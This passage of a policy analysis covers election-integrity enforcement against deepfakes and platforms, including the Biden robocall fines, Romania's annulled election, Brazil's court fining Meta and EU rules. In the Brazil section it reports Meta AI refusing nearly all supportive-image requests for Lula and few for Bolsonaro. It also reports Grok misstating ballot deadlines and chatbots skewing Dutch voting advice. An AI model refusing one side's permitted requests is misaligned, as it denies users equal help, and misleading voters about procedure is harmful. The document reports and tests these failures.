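Nunes Marques took over the court promising restraint, and has defended minimal intervention except in cases of serious disinformation, requests for votes and attacks on a person's honour (Feitosa, 2026, *Pacote de decisões de Nunes Marques censura críticas ao PT*). Those exceptions cover most of what campaigns complain about. By late October, *Kassio repete padrão de Moraes em 2022 ao acolher pedidos de retirada* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reported that he was granting removal requests in the same pattern as Alexandre de Moraes, the court's president during the 2022 election, whom Bolsonaro's supporters regard as a censor. Different Brazilian presidents appointed the two judges, so the resemblance suggests that the rules and the volume of complaints shape the results more than the judge's politics does. A new court president is therefore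 unlikely to bring much restraint unless the rules are also narrowed.

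## Punishing offenders and annulling elections

A removal order takes down a fake but does almost nothing to punish its maker. Fines and prison sentences are meant to discourage people from making more, and in extreme cases a court can annul the election. All of these measures usually come after most of the harm is done, and their record so far is poor.

### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a calculating offender when its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a fake is worth $100,000 to the consultant who makes it, investigators identify one maker in ten, and courts convict half of those identified. The chance of a penalty is then 5%, so a fine of $1 million costs the consultant $50,000 on average, and the fine would have to exceed $2 million to make the fake unprofitable.

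If the ruling comes after polling day, the offender also keeps the whole gain, because nobody can take back the votes. Removing the fake early reduces the gain even if nobody finds the maker. The table assumes that early removal destroys three-quarters of the fake's value.

| Situation | Value of the fake | Chance of a penalty | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late ruling, one maker in ten identified | $100,000 | 5% | $2 million |
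| Late ruling, three in ten identified | $100,000 | 15% | About $670,000 |
| Early removal, one in ten identified | $25,000 | 5% | $500,000 |
| Early removal, three in ten identified | $25,000 | 15% | About $170,000 |

With these invented figures, early removal helps more than tripling the number of makers identified. The calculation also assumes that offenders pay their fines. If only half of them do, every figure in the last column doubles. No fine is large enough to deter a foreign operative whom no court can reach.

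### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got an automated phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for November, wrongly implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting then. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. The magician went to the press within weeks and Kramer admitted organising the calls, so the authorities could easily identify the offender.

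The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, proposed a $6 million fine that May, its first involving generative AI, according to Fortune (2024). The FCC (2024) relied on an older rule, accusing Kramer of spoofing, which means displaying a false caller number. Posting the same recording on TikTok would not have broken that rule. When the agency finalized the fine in September, its chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned imitators that "we will find you and you will pay", as NEPM's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024) reported.

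Kramer has not paid. The FCC cannot seize the money itself and depends on the Justice Department to sue for it. Robocall fines often go uncollected. The Wall Street Journal found in 2019 that the agency had imposed $208 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790.

The state's criminal case failed too. Prosecutors brought more than two dozen charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, which could have put Kramer in prison for decades. Kramer testified that the calls were a warning about the dangers of AI. The defence also argued that the charges did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary and Biden was not on the ballot. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all charges, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

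Five months later, in a lawsuit by the League of Women Voters, a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Kramer had not appeared in court to defend the case, and told AP he would not pay this either.

Only Lingo Telecom, the company that had carried the calls, agreed to pay. It settled with the FCC for $1 million, half of what the agency had first sought, WBUR (2024) reported. A phone company is easier to punish than a consultant because it needs the regulator's goodwill to stay in business. It can also check who its customers are before it carries more calls.

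Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, argue that laws should punish deceptive conduct whether or not it involves AI. They would require proof of intent and focus on candidates, campaigns and paid consultants. The New Hampshire trial partly supports them. Kramer could have used the same argument about Biden's status to contest a charge under a law against deepfakes of "candidates", but not under a law against misleading people about the effect of voting.

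Even then, a conviction may be overturned. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Federal prosecutors charged him under a nineteenth-century law against conspiring to deprive people of their rights, and a jury convicted him in 2023. In 2025, almost nine years after the posts, an appeals court overturned the conviction because the prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy.

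### Missing labels in American campaigns

Most American election deepfake laws require a label on at least some AI content, but campaigns seldom add one. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune reported that month that more than 70% of them did not disclose their use of AI.

Disclosure looks worse for written material and still images. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined websites, emails and posts on X from 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. The researchers' software classed 7.6% of text samples and 6.1% of images as AI-generated. They found only one disclosure across all the websites, and it did not specify what AI had made. They then checked 505 of the flagged images on X by hand and found that neither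 the candidates nor the platform had labelled any of them.

Some of those images probably needed no label, because the image detector makes mistakes. When the researchers tested it on 340 images from an earlier study, it wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 labelled as not AI-generated, or roughly 10%. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaign images, so at the same error rate false alarms alone could account for every flag. If any of the flags are right, the error rate on campaign photographs must be lower than 10%, but nobody knows by how much. The finding about labels is more reliable, because even if only 100 of the 505 images came from AI, finding no label on any of them would suggest that fewer than about 3% of such images carry one.

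A missing label is not always an offence. Nearly all the state laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before a vote. An AI picture of a candidate in front of a flag may need no label. So neither the Wesleyan figure nor the 505 images measures how many campaigns broke the law. To count violations, somebody would have to check each item against its state's rules and judge how deceptive it was.

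Gueorguieva and colleagues also tested whether the laws changed how much AI content campaigns produced. They compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, allowing for changes that affected every state in the same year. Across all offices, they found no clear difference. Candidates for Congress used slightly less AI content under a state law, but the researchers warn that the law may not be the cause. The test could also miss an effect on deceptive content, because a law could stop every deceptive deepfake in a state without reducing the number of harmless AI pictures. The study also did not cover video, where the most damaging fakes are likely to be.

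Enforcement is the weakest part of these laws. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, there has been too little litigation under them to set a precedent on which uses of AI they cover. Opponents have sued to overturn some of the laws, but that is different from a state taking a campaign to court over a missing label. The Federal Election Commission could not fill the gap because it lacked a quorum.

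Campaigns have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. The study cites an experiment by Matthew Dempsey (2026) in which voters who saw an AI disclosure thought the candidate less authentic and less trustworthy. Campaigns that leave the disclosure out have so far faced almost no consequences. A modest fine that an official could impose within days would probably change more behaviour than a prison term that no prosecutor seeks.

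Spending records could help officials find cases of AI manipulation. In the study, 129 candidates reported paying for AI tools, but only four paid for one that makes images, audio or video. Free tools leave no spending record, and a consultant's invoice doesn't have to mention AI. The researchers would require campaigns to itemise their spending on AI and state what they use it for.

### South Korea's indictments

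South Korea prosecutes election offences on a scale that American states do not attempt. After the local elections of 3 June 2026, prosecutors indicted 1,947 people and detained 28 of them, according to The Korea Daily's *Election Law Violations* (2026). The accused included 138 winning candidates.

The total covers every kind of election offence, and the newspaper does not report how many of these cases involved AI. The share is probably small, since the election commission referred very few people to the police over deepfakes around the 2025 presidential election.

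Two features of South Korean law still make its threats of punishment more credible than most. Prosecutors normally have six months after polling day to bring charges, which is why the totals came out on 3 December. A winner also loses office if a court imposes a fine of one million won (several hundred dollars) or more for an election offence, and the minimum fine for breaking the deepfake ban is ten times that. A candidate who wins with the help of a deepfake would therefore probably lose the seat if convicted, even if the conviction came late. The threat of losing office does not deter an anonymous supporter who holds none, and it gives prosecutors great power over elected politicians.

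### Romania's cancelled election

Romania went further than punishing a candidate. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, won the first round of its presidential election with 23% of the vote. Polls had put his support at about 5%, according to OSW's *Romania* (2024). Elena Lasconi, a pro-European centrist, came second, four points behind. The prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, missed the run-off by fewer than 3,000 votes.

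The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified reports from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. The reports described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that may have campaigned for Georgescu (Charter 97, *Romania's Constitutional Court Annuls Presidential Election Results*, 2024). PISM (2024) adds that the files covered 85,000 cyberattacks and influencers with more than eight million followers. According to the files, one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. The files suggested that a foreign state was involved, but they contained little that would let an outsider check this.

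The court annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before the run-off, when Romanians abroad were already voting. Its judges were unanimous and acted on their own initiative, although the deadline for complaints had passed.

Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process*, summarises the judges' reasons. One candidate had gained an unfair advantage through the hidden use of digital technology and AI and favourable treatment by social media platforms. Posts promoting that candidate lacked the marks that Romanian law requires on election advertising. The candidate's declared budget of zero also contradicted the intelligence files. The judges concluded that voters had been misled and had therefore not chosen freely.

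AI had a small part in this. The judges named it as one of the means of manipulation, but most of the published evidence concerned coordinated accounts, paid influencers and unlabelled posts. The judges did not estimate how many votes these methods changed. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of third place, and nobody has shown whether the campaign won him more votes than that.

Critics objected at once. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) pointed out that the court had refused to annul the first round four days earlier. OSW called the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful. Lasconi, who lost her place in the run-off, condemned the decision, while Ciolacu, who gained another chance at the presidency, supported it. According to Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections*, the court's president,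 Simina Tănăsescu, later replied that the judges could not have established the violation sooner. She said that once the files showed a spectacular rise in popularity with no declared spending, the judges had to examine it.

The European Court of Human Rights (2025) rejected Georgescu's challenge to the annulment because the right he relied on covers only elections to a legislature. It did not decide whether the annulment was justified. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should not annul an election based on classified intelligence alone, and should state the violations and the evidence precisely.

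Romania held the new election in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the election bureau had barred in March with the Constitutional Court's approval. George Simion, a nationalist who had promised to bring Georgescu back into power, won 41% in the first round, compared with the roughly 37% that he and Georgescu had won together in 2024. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, then beat Simion in the run-off with about 54%. Turnout reached 65%, so the annulment had not discouraged Romanians from voting. Simion asked the court to annul this election too, and it refused.

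### What came out later

Within weeks of the annulment, the investigative site Snoop reported that Romania's tax authority had traced part of the TikTok promotion to a campaign paid for by the National Liberal Party, which was then in government. The party said it had never intended to promote Georgescu. The finding shows how easily officials can misidentify who is behind a campaign when they have only a few days to decide, though it does not rule out Russian involvement.

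Prosecutors charged Georgescu and Horațiu Potra, the leader of a mercenary group, over an alleged post-annulment plot against the constitutional order. In August 2026 the High Court allowed the trial of the two men and 20 other defendants to go ahead (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). A conviction would not show that the annulment was justified, because the alleged plot came after it. In November another court put Georgescu under house arrest in a separate fraud case.

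The government still has not published a full account of the 2024 campaign. On 27 November 2026 President Dan said in Brussels that the court had annulled the election over undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu (2026), in *VIDEO Nicușor Dan*). Within hours he added that Russia had nonetheless tried to manipulate the vote. He also suggested dropping a separate report on the annulment in favour of a wider review of Russian influence (Elbers (2026), in *2024*). On 3 December he said that a coming report would describe Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*). By then Simion's party, AUR, had published its own 432-page report.

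Dan's legal point was correct, since the court's reasoning rests on hidden promotion, unmarked advertising and campaign money. But many Romanians had been hearing for two years that the court had saved the country from Moscow. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) describes a public that has lost trust in institutions and split into two camps, each with its own explanation. Even Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, calls the annulment a black stain on its history (Novacovici, *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*, 2026).

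### When a court should annul

Only annulment can take away everything a candidate gains from manipulation, even if nobody identifies the people responsible. This makes it powerful in the deterrence example, where a fine for an unmarked advert would have meant little to a candidate about to become president.

Annulling an election is a poor deterrent if the manipulator wants disorder. A hostile government that wants Romanians to distrust their elections may be as pleased with a cancelled vote as with a friendly president. Also, if judges will annul a result because somebody secretly promoted the winner, a party that expects to lose can pay for fake accounts that praise its opponent and then pretend to discover them. A court that the government controls could annul the result without the fake accounts.

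Austria had a stronger case for annulment in 2016, when its Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential run-off because officials had mishandled postal votes. The judges questioned dozens of witnesses in public and found that the breaches affected 77,926 votes, more than the winning margin of 30,863. They did not need to prove that anyone had cheated. The same candidate won the repeat election, and the losing side had little reason to think that the judges had chosen the president.

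A judge cannot use this method to count votes changed by TikTok videos. The persuasion experiments measured average shifts in opinion among people who had agreed to take part, and no court could turn those into a number of ballots. False information about voting is a stronger ground for annulment. If a fake like the Connolly video persuaded people in a city that the polls were closed, turnout there would fall visibly below that of similar places, and judges could compare the missing votes with the winning margin.

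Romania had milder options earlier. An election authority can check for unmarked adverts and a declared budget of zero during a campaign, without secret intelligence. Romania's could have demanded labels and accounts before anyone voted. A political scientist interviewed by Ungureanu (2026), in *INTERVIU. „Ce am văzut la anularea alegerilor a fost disperarea instituțiilor statului*, says it remains unclear what the state's institutions knew about Georgescu's campaign by then. If they knew enough to act in early November, the annulment was partly a result of their delay.

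## Supervising platforms and AI companies

Only the company can change the system that spread a post, so a supervisor has to be able to make the company act. Removing the post or fining its maker leaves that system unchanged. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court tried to make Meta act in the last days of the 2026 presidential race. On 10 November, 16 days after the run-off, its seven judges unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million for carrying out some of their orders late, incompletely or not at all.

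### Seventeen orders to Meta

In TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), Marco Aurélio Bellizze, the judge who prepared the case, writes that President Lula's coalition accused Meta of selectively limiting the reach of posts by the coalition and its allies. The coalition also complained about restrictions on its advertising account, 255 apparently fake profiles, unlabelled AI content, and adverts from people with no right to run them. Another complaint concerned Meta AI, the company's assistant. Pontes (2026) reports in *Ao TSE, Meta nega tratamento desigual entre candidaturas presidenciais* that users said it made pictures supporting Flávio Bolsonaro but refused the same requests for Lula.

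In mid-October Bellizze issued 17 urgent orders, which the full court confirmed. They relied on the court's rules, which require platforms to take care of the integrity of elections. Bellizze described the orders as corrections to Meta's tools that did not restrict people's opinions, although one required Meta to block new synthetic content during the blackout around polling day. His opinion sorts the results roughly as follows.

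| Result | What the court had ordered |
|---|---|
| Done | Lift wrongful restrictions on the Lula campaign's advertising account; deliver promotion it had paid for but not received; check the labels on 1,204 posts |
| Done late | Suspend adverts from people not entitled to run them; finish investigating the suspect profiles |
| Done in part | Stop reducing the reach of political posts; have people review automatic restrictions on campaigns' advertising accounts; fix the labelling of synthetic content; apply the same criterion to both candidates in Meta AI |
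| Not done | Report within 48 hours on the steps taken |

The label check shows how many violations a complaint can uncover. Meta told the court that it had removed 720 of the 1,204 posts, that 270 already had a proper label, and that 214 had nothing to do with the election. So about 60% of the listed posts broke the rules, and Meta removed them only after somebody else had compiled the list.

Meta's own figures on its assistant were worse. Before the company made corrections, Meta AI refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other. *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas* (Macia, 2026) reports that these were requests for supportive images and that the candidate with the high refusal rate was Lula. A request for an image supporting Bolsonaro was therefore about 40 times as likely to be granted as one for an image supporting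 Lula (75.3% against 1.9%).

The cause may have been a careless list of blocked words rather than a deliberate choice by Meta. Meta told the court it had taken extra steps so that the assistant would also reject prompts containing the candidates' first names. This suggests a filter that recognised "Lula" but let through requests that said only "Flávio", although the court did not establish what went wrong. The fix made the assistant refuse more requests, so Meta moved towards equal treatment by helping neither side.

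Bellizze had first set a penalty of R$500,000 for each day of delay. On 19 October he gave Meta another 24 hours and doubled the rate. Electoral prosecutors then asked for the fine, citing problems with both the distribution of political content and the AI tool, according to *MPE pede multa à Meta por descumprir ordem do TSE* (Fontes, 2026). The final sum covers three days at the lower rate (R$1.5 million) and six at the higher one (R$6 million). Bellizze based the amount on Meta's conduct as a whole rather than on each failure separately. He cited delay, incomplete compliance, and information that was hard to check because Meta had supplied it in English, as totals or as general assurances. He refused a request to raise the fine to R$10 million.

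Meta's R$7.5 million fine goes to the public fund that supports Brazil's parties, not to Lula's party alone (Jornal de Brasília, *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual*, 2026). The fine is worth less than $2 million, which is trivial for Meta. With revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, the company takes in that amount in about five minutes.

### What the judges could not check

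The fine punishes Meta only for how it responded to a court. Lula's coalition had used a fast procedure that does not allow expert examination. The judges decided whether Meta had complied from the documents in the file, some of them confidential, and nobody inspected the software. Bellizze wrote that a finding of intent to favour a candidate would need robust proof, which this procedure could not provide. He also declined to find that Meta had shown contempt for the court.

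According to JC's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (2026), the court will keep investigating whether Meta favoured anyone, with no date for a decision. The coalition's lawyer, Angelo Longo Ferraro, told the judges that Meta called everything an error but could not explain why the errors hurt only one side. His question is fair, and the image requests give it some support, but it relies on errors selected by one party.

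Meta called the accusations "false and unfounded" and argued that outside studies of its feeds had ignored repeat views and the two campaigns' different strategies. It said Lula posted more often than Bolsonaro and reached more people in total, but Bolsonaro reached more people per post (Richter (2026), in *Meta nega ao TSE distribuição enviesada de conteúdo em campanhas*).

Both halves of that claim can be true without settling the matter. Suppose one candidate publishes 10 videos that get two million views each, and the other publishes 30 that get one million each. The first has twice as many views per video and the second has 50% more views overall, so either could complain. The gap might come from better videos, keener followers or a hidden penalty, and the view counts would be the same in each case. Bellizze himself had observed that electoral law guarantees candidates equal rules but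 not equal results.

An examiner checking the rules would need to see which filters Meta applied to each account, and ideally rerun the ranking with the candidates swapped. The court had some of this material but kept the technical documents on the algorithms secret, even from the coalition that brought the case. Withholding them from a rival campaign is reasonable, because anyone who knows exactly how a feed ranks posts can exploit it, but that risk is a poor reason not to appoint an independent expert under a duty of confidence.

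The assistant was much easier to test. Anyone can send a chatbot 100 requests about one candidate and the same 100 about the other, changing only the name. A chatbot that treated both candidates alike would almost never refuse 25 requests about one and 98 about the other. An electoral court could run such a test in an afternoon, before the campaign starts, without the company's help.

Brazil has started to build a more lasting system of supervision. TSE's *Portaria nº 463 de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026), the order on platforms' compliance plans, requires each plan to let others measure independently how far the company has met its duties. Companies must also disclose what the public needs to follow the results, except details that would undermine the safeguards. This partly addresses the complaint that the plans might stay unpublished. Whether it would have helped in October depends on what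 the companies put in their plans.

### Who enforces what in the EU

The EU divides this work among several laws and kinds of supervisor. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections. They must repeat the assessment every year and pay for an independent audit. Only the European Commission enforces these duties, while national regulators such as Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán supervise other services and the Act's more ordinary obligations.

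The Commission can demand internal documents, question staff, inspect offices and, in urgent cases, order temporary measures. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would be about $12 billion. It can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, which for Meta would be about $27 million a day, compared with the R$1 million a day that Bellizze set.

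A second law, on political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires labels and payment details, and restricts the use of personal data to target adverts. A company needs a person's explicit consent to use their data this way, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political adverts. A notice attached to the advert must disclose whether AI helped to target or deliver it, but need not disclose that AI made the picture.

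Meta banned political adverts in the EU in response to this law, which it called unworkable, and Google stopped selling them there too. As a result, an advert that slips through a company's ban is likely to carry none of the details that the law was meant to give voters.

The AI Act is the only one of these laws that deals directly with persuasion. It lists as "high-risk" any AI system intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. Software whose output voters don't see directly, such as a tool for planning canvassers' routes, is excluded. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

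The Act's coverage depends heavily on the word "intended", which refers to the purpose that the provider states in its instructions and advertising. The Act plainly covers a chatbot that a party builds to win votes, but not a general assistant, even if millions of people ask it about the election, because its maker can say that it built the product for homework and recipes. A campaign that adapts a general model to persuade voters can become the responsible provider. The law therefore covers some of the cheap models that researchers trained to persuade in the British experiments, but it would not have covered Meta AI's refusals.

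Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. This ban is unlikely to cover accurate arguments. Since August 2026 providers have had to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally has had to disclose that it is one. Providers of generators already on the market before August got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output.

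| EU law | What it controls in elections | Main supervisor | In force | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Risks from the design of very large platforms and search engines | European Commission | Since 2023 for the first large platforms | 6% of turnover |
| Political advertising regulation | Labels, sponsors and targeting of political adverts | National authorities | October 2025 | 6% of turnover or budget |
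| AI Act, transparency rules | Chatbots, deepfakes and marks on AI content | Mostly national authorities | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | AI intended to influence votes | Mostly data protection authorities | December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

These laws may not cover a chatbot. The Digital Services Act lists platforms and search engines, so an assistant that searches the web faces the strictest duties only if it has enough users and the Commission designates it. Until then, nobody has to assess how it affects elections. If a company builds its assistant into a large platform, as Meta has done, the Commission can at least treat the assistant as part of the platform's risks.

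### A legal right to look inside

Earlier laws on platforms mostly let regulators ask questions. The Digital Services Act also gives outside researchers a right to data. They can ask a large platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts, in machine-readable form. Since 29 October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to seek internal data, such as data on how a feed ranks posts.

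Researchers who want internal data apply to a national regulator, usually the one in Ireland, where most of the companies have their European headquarters. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and explain how they will protect the data. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes to the request on the grounds that it does not hold the data, or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets.

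This route is much better suited to studying the last election than to supervising the current one. The regulator has up to 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to decide on an application, which is longer than most campaigns. A group that wanted to monitor a feed during an October election would have to know in June which data it needed.

Even public data can reach researchers too late to be used before a vote. In February 2025, about two weeks before Germany's general election, a Berlin court ordered X to give the research group Democracy Reporting International access to public data about the campaign. X contested the order, and Germans voted before the dispute was over. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had also made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

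Regulators have stronger rights than researchers, but they need people with the expertise to use those rights. A commission given a full copy of a ranking system would learn little from reading it. It would have to run experiments, probably with help from the company's engineers. This is one reason to give the job to a large body like the European Commission rather than to 27 election authorities. The need for expertise is also why the lack of an expert in the Brazilian case matters more than the size of the fine.

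### The slow cases against TikTok and X

The Commission opened its main election case on 17 December 2024, eleven days after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential vote. It is examining whether TikTok did enough to address undeclared political promotion and coordinated fake accounts that exploit its recommendations. Earlier that month it had ordered TikTok to preserve data on elections in the EU. Without such an order, a company may delete the evidence in the ordinary course of business.

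*TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (Hodea, 2026) reports that the case was still undecided in October 2026. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission could not open a case just because Romania complained, and had to examine the evidence first. The Commission is also studying how TikTok behaved in other countries' elections. TikTok reported in April 2025 that it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians during 2024, and more than 5,500 items about the election that broke its misinformation rules. As with the British pilot, these counts leave out whatever the search missed.

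The European Commission has moved faster on other faults in the same feed. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, it accuses TikTok of drawing users into streams of videos about sadness or body image. The case concerns mental health, not elections, but it rests on the same duties to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission is evidently willing to challenge the design of a recommendation system.

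In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation into X, the Commission fined the company €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found that X sold blue ticks that users took as proof of identity, ran an inadequate public archive of adverts, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. X has challenged the fine in the EU's General Court.

All three breaches matter for elections. A blue tick makes an impostor more convincing, the archive lets journalists see who is paying for adverts, and researchers need the data to find covert networks. Officials could establish all three without deciding whether a political statement was true. The harder part of the investigation, on how X deals with illegal content and disinformation, stayed open after the fine.

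### A political executive as referee

The European Commission, Europe's most powerful platform regulator, is also the EU's executive. National governments nominate its members, the European Parliament approves them, and most of them have had careers in party politics. The Commission also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the large platforms are based. Few people would call a platform regulator independent if it were a national minister with these same powers.

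Critics' best example is a letter that Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the Digital Services Act, published in August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. In it, he reminded Musk of his duties under the Act and warned about harmful content. The Commission said Breton had not agreed the letter with its president, Ursula von der Leyen. The letter led to no penalty, but a politician had publicly linked a regulator's powers to one candidate's interview in the middle of a campaign.

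Discussing the Romanian case, Regnier answered that the Commission does not try to influence results or favour candidates, and only wants the vote to reflect citizens' will. A biased regulator could say the same. The Commission's duty to publish its reasons and the courts' power to annul its decisions offer better protection. These safeguards are adequate for a company facing a fine, even if the process takes years. But a candidate whose posts lost reach because a platform feared action by the Commission would have much less chance of proving it.

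The Commission has some distance from the elections it supervises. It had no candidate in Ireland's presidential election, and no Irish minister controls it. It had a more obvious interest in Romania's election, where the first-round winner was hostile to much of what the EU does. It can also face pressure from the US. After the Commission fined X, the US government barred Breton and four European campaigners from entering the country, and a Commission that wants a trade deal has a reason to go easy on American companies.

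The objection is therefore weak where a company has broken a duty that anyone can check, like keeping an archive of adverts. It is stronger where the Commission has to judge whether a platform did enough about disinformation, because the standard is vague and a political motive would be easy to hide. The Commission's case against TikTok requires this kind of judgement, which may be part of why it is taking so long.

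### A Dutch test of voting advice

A smaller and more independent body, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), produced one of the most useful pieces of supervision so far. On 21 October 2025, eight days before the general election, it published a test of four chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French company Mistral's assistant.

The Netherlands has many parties, and voters often use two established websites, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to find the party closest to their views. These sites ask people to respond to political statements and compare the answers with the parties' positions. The authority's staff used the same kind of information to build profiles of imaginary voters whose opinions matched a particular party. They gave the profiles to the chatbots, asked for voting advice and checked which party came first.

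In 56% of cases the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. One chatbot did so in more than 80% of cases. The chatbots tended to recommend the PVV to voters with right-wing profiles and the alliance to those with left-wing profiles. They almost never put the centrist Christian Democrats first, even for people who agreed with them. If a test used the same number of profiles for each of 15 parties, an accurate adviser would put one of any two given parties first in about 13% of cases.

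The models may have repeated the party names that appeared most often in their training text, since both favoured parties attract a lot of coverage. The two parties were also opponents, so the result does not imply that the companies took sides. It is still a problem for the parties in the centre. Unlike participants in the persuasion studies, these imaginary voters had asked for help, so they would have had little reason to resist the answer.

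The test measured the advice chatbots gave, but not how many Dutch people asked a chatbot whom to vote for or followed its advice. The profiles were tidier than real people's opinions, and the companies change their models so often that the figures were probably out of date within months. But the authority did not need anyone's permission to run the test, and it published the results while voters could still use them. It told people not to rely on chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to stop their products from giving it.

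It had far less power to make them stop. Under EU data protection law it can order a company to change or halt the way it handles personal data, and fine it up to 4% of turnover. The law gives political opinions special protection, so the authority has a reason to ask what happens to a voter's answers. But recommending the wrong party is not in itself a breach of data protection law. For companies that operate across the EU, another country's authority usually leads, in this case Ireland's or France's. The Dutch authority could act alone only in an emergency, for at most three months.

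The authority may have more powers from December 2027, because the AI Act generally assigns supervision of vote-influencing systems to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies. A chatbot marketed as a voting adviser would probably count as such a system, but ChatGPT probably would not, so the authority might still be unable to supervise the products it tested.

Its proposed remedy resembles Meta's fix in Brazil. Refusing all voting advice treats the parties equally and is simple to check. It also sends people elsewhere, which works well in a country with two reliable advice sites but less well where the alternative is a partisan video. A chatbot that refuses all questions about elections also won't tell people where to vote. Companies could avoid this by having chatbots decline to recommend a party but still answer questions about procedure from official sources.

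### What companies promise

AI companies still mostly supervise themselves. OpenAI bans the use of its products for political campaigning, and in January 2024 it suspended a developer that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. The company said that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the leading candidates in the month before that year's election. That figure doesn't include the requests it failed to block, and the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, in which every AI tool tested produced convincing election fakes, suggest that many still get through.

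Officials can sometimes get results just by embarrassing a company. After Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, Grok wrongly told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had passed in several states. The chief election officials of five states published a letter to Musk, and Grok began directing people with voting questions to a government website. This dispute was simpler than most because the error was about procedure, the officials knew the correct answer, and no one at the company had a reason to defend the error.

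In February 2024, 20 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference, their biggest joint effort. They promised to work on marking AI content, to look for deceptive election fakes on their services and to respond appropriately. The accord covered convincing images, audio and video but not text, so it did not apply to the chatbot arguments that researchers have since found persuasive. It focused on that year's elections and had no deadlines, no one assigned to check progress, and no penalty for companies that did nothing. X signed, but xAI, the separate company that then made Grok, did not. That August, Grok began producing realistic pictures of candidates for X's paying users, with few restrictions.

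Companies can easily abandon voluntary rules. X left the EU's code of practice on disinformation in 2023, and Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump, who disliked it, took office. Meta was entitled to do this, but a supervisor whose policy changes with the government is a weak safeguard against that government.

Some company work is more useful, especially when outsiders can repeat it. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same thing from opposite sides, such as an essay in favour of each American party's policy, and a grader compares the quality of the two answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Meta's Llama 4 only 66%, though all of these models are now old. An obvious weakness is that Claude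 did the grading. The test also covered mainly American politics, and it used single answers rather than long conversations. But Anthropic released the method, so a regulator could substitute its own grader and its country's parties. A test like this on image requests would have caught the gap in Meta AI.

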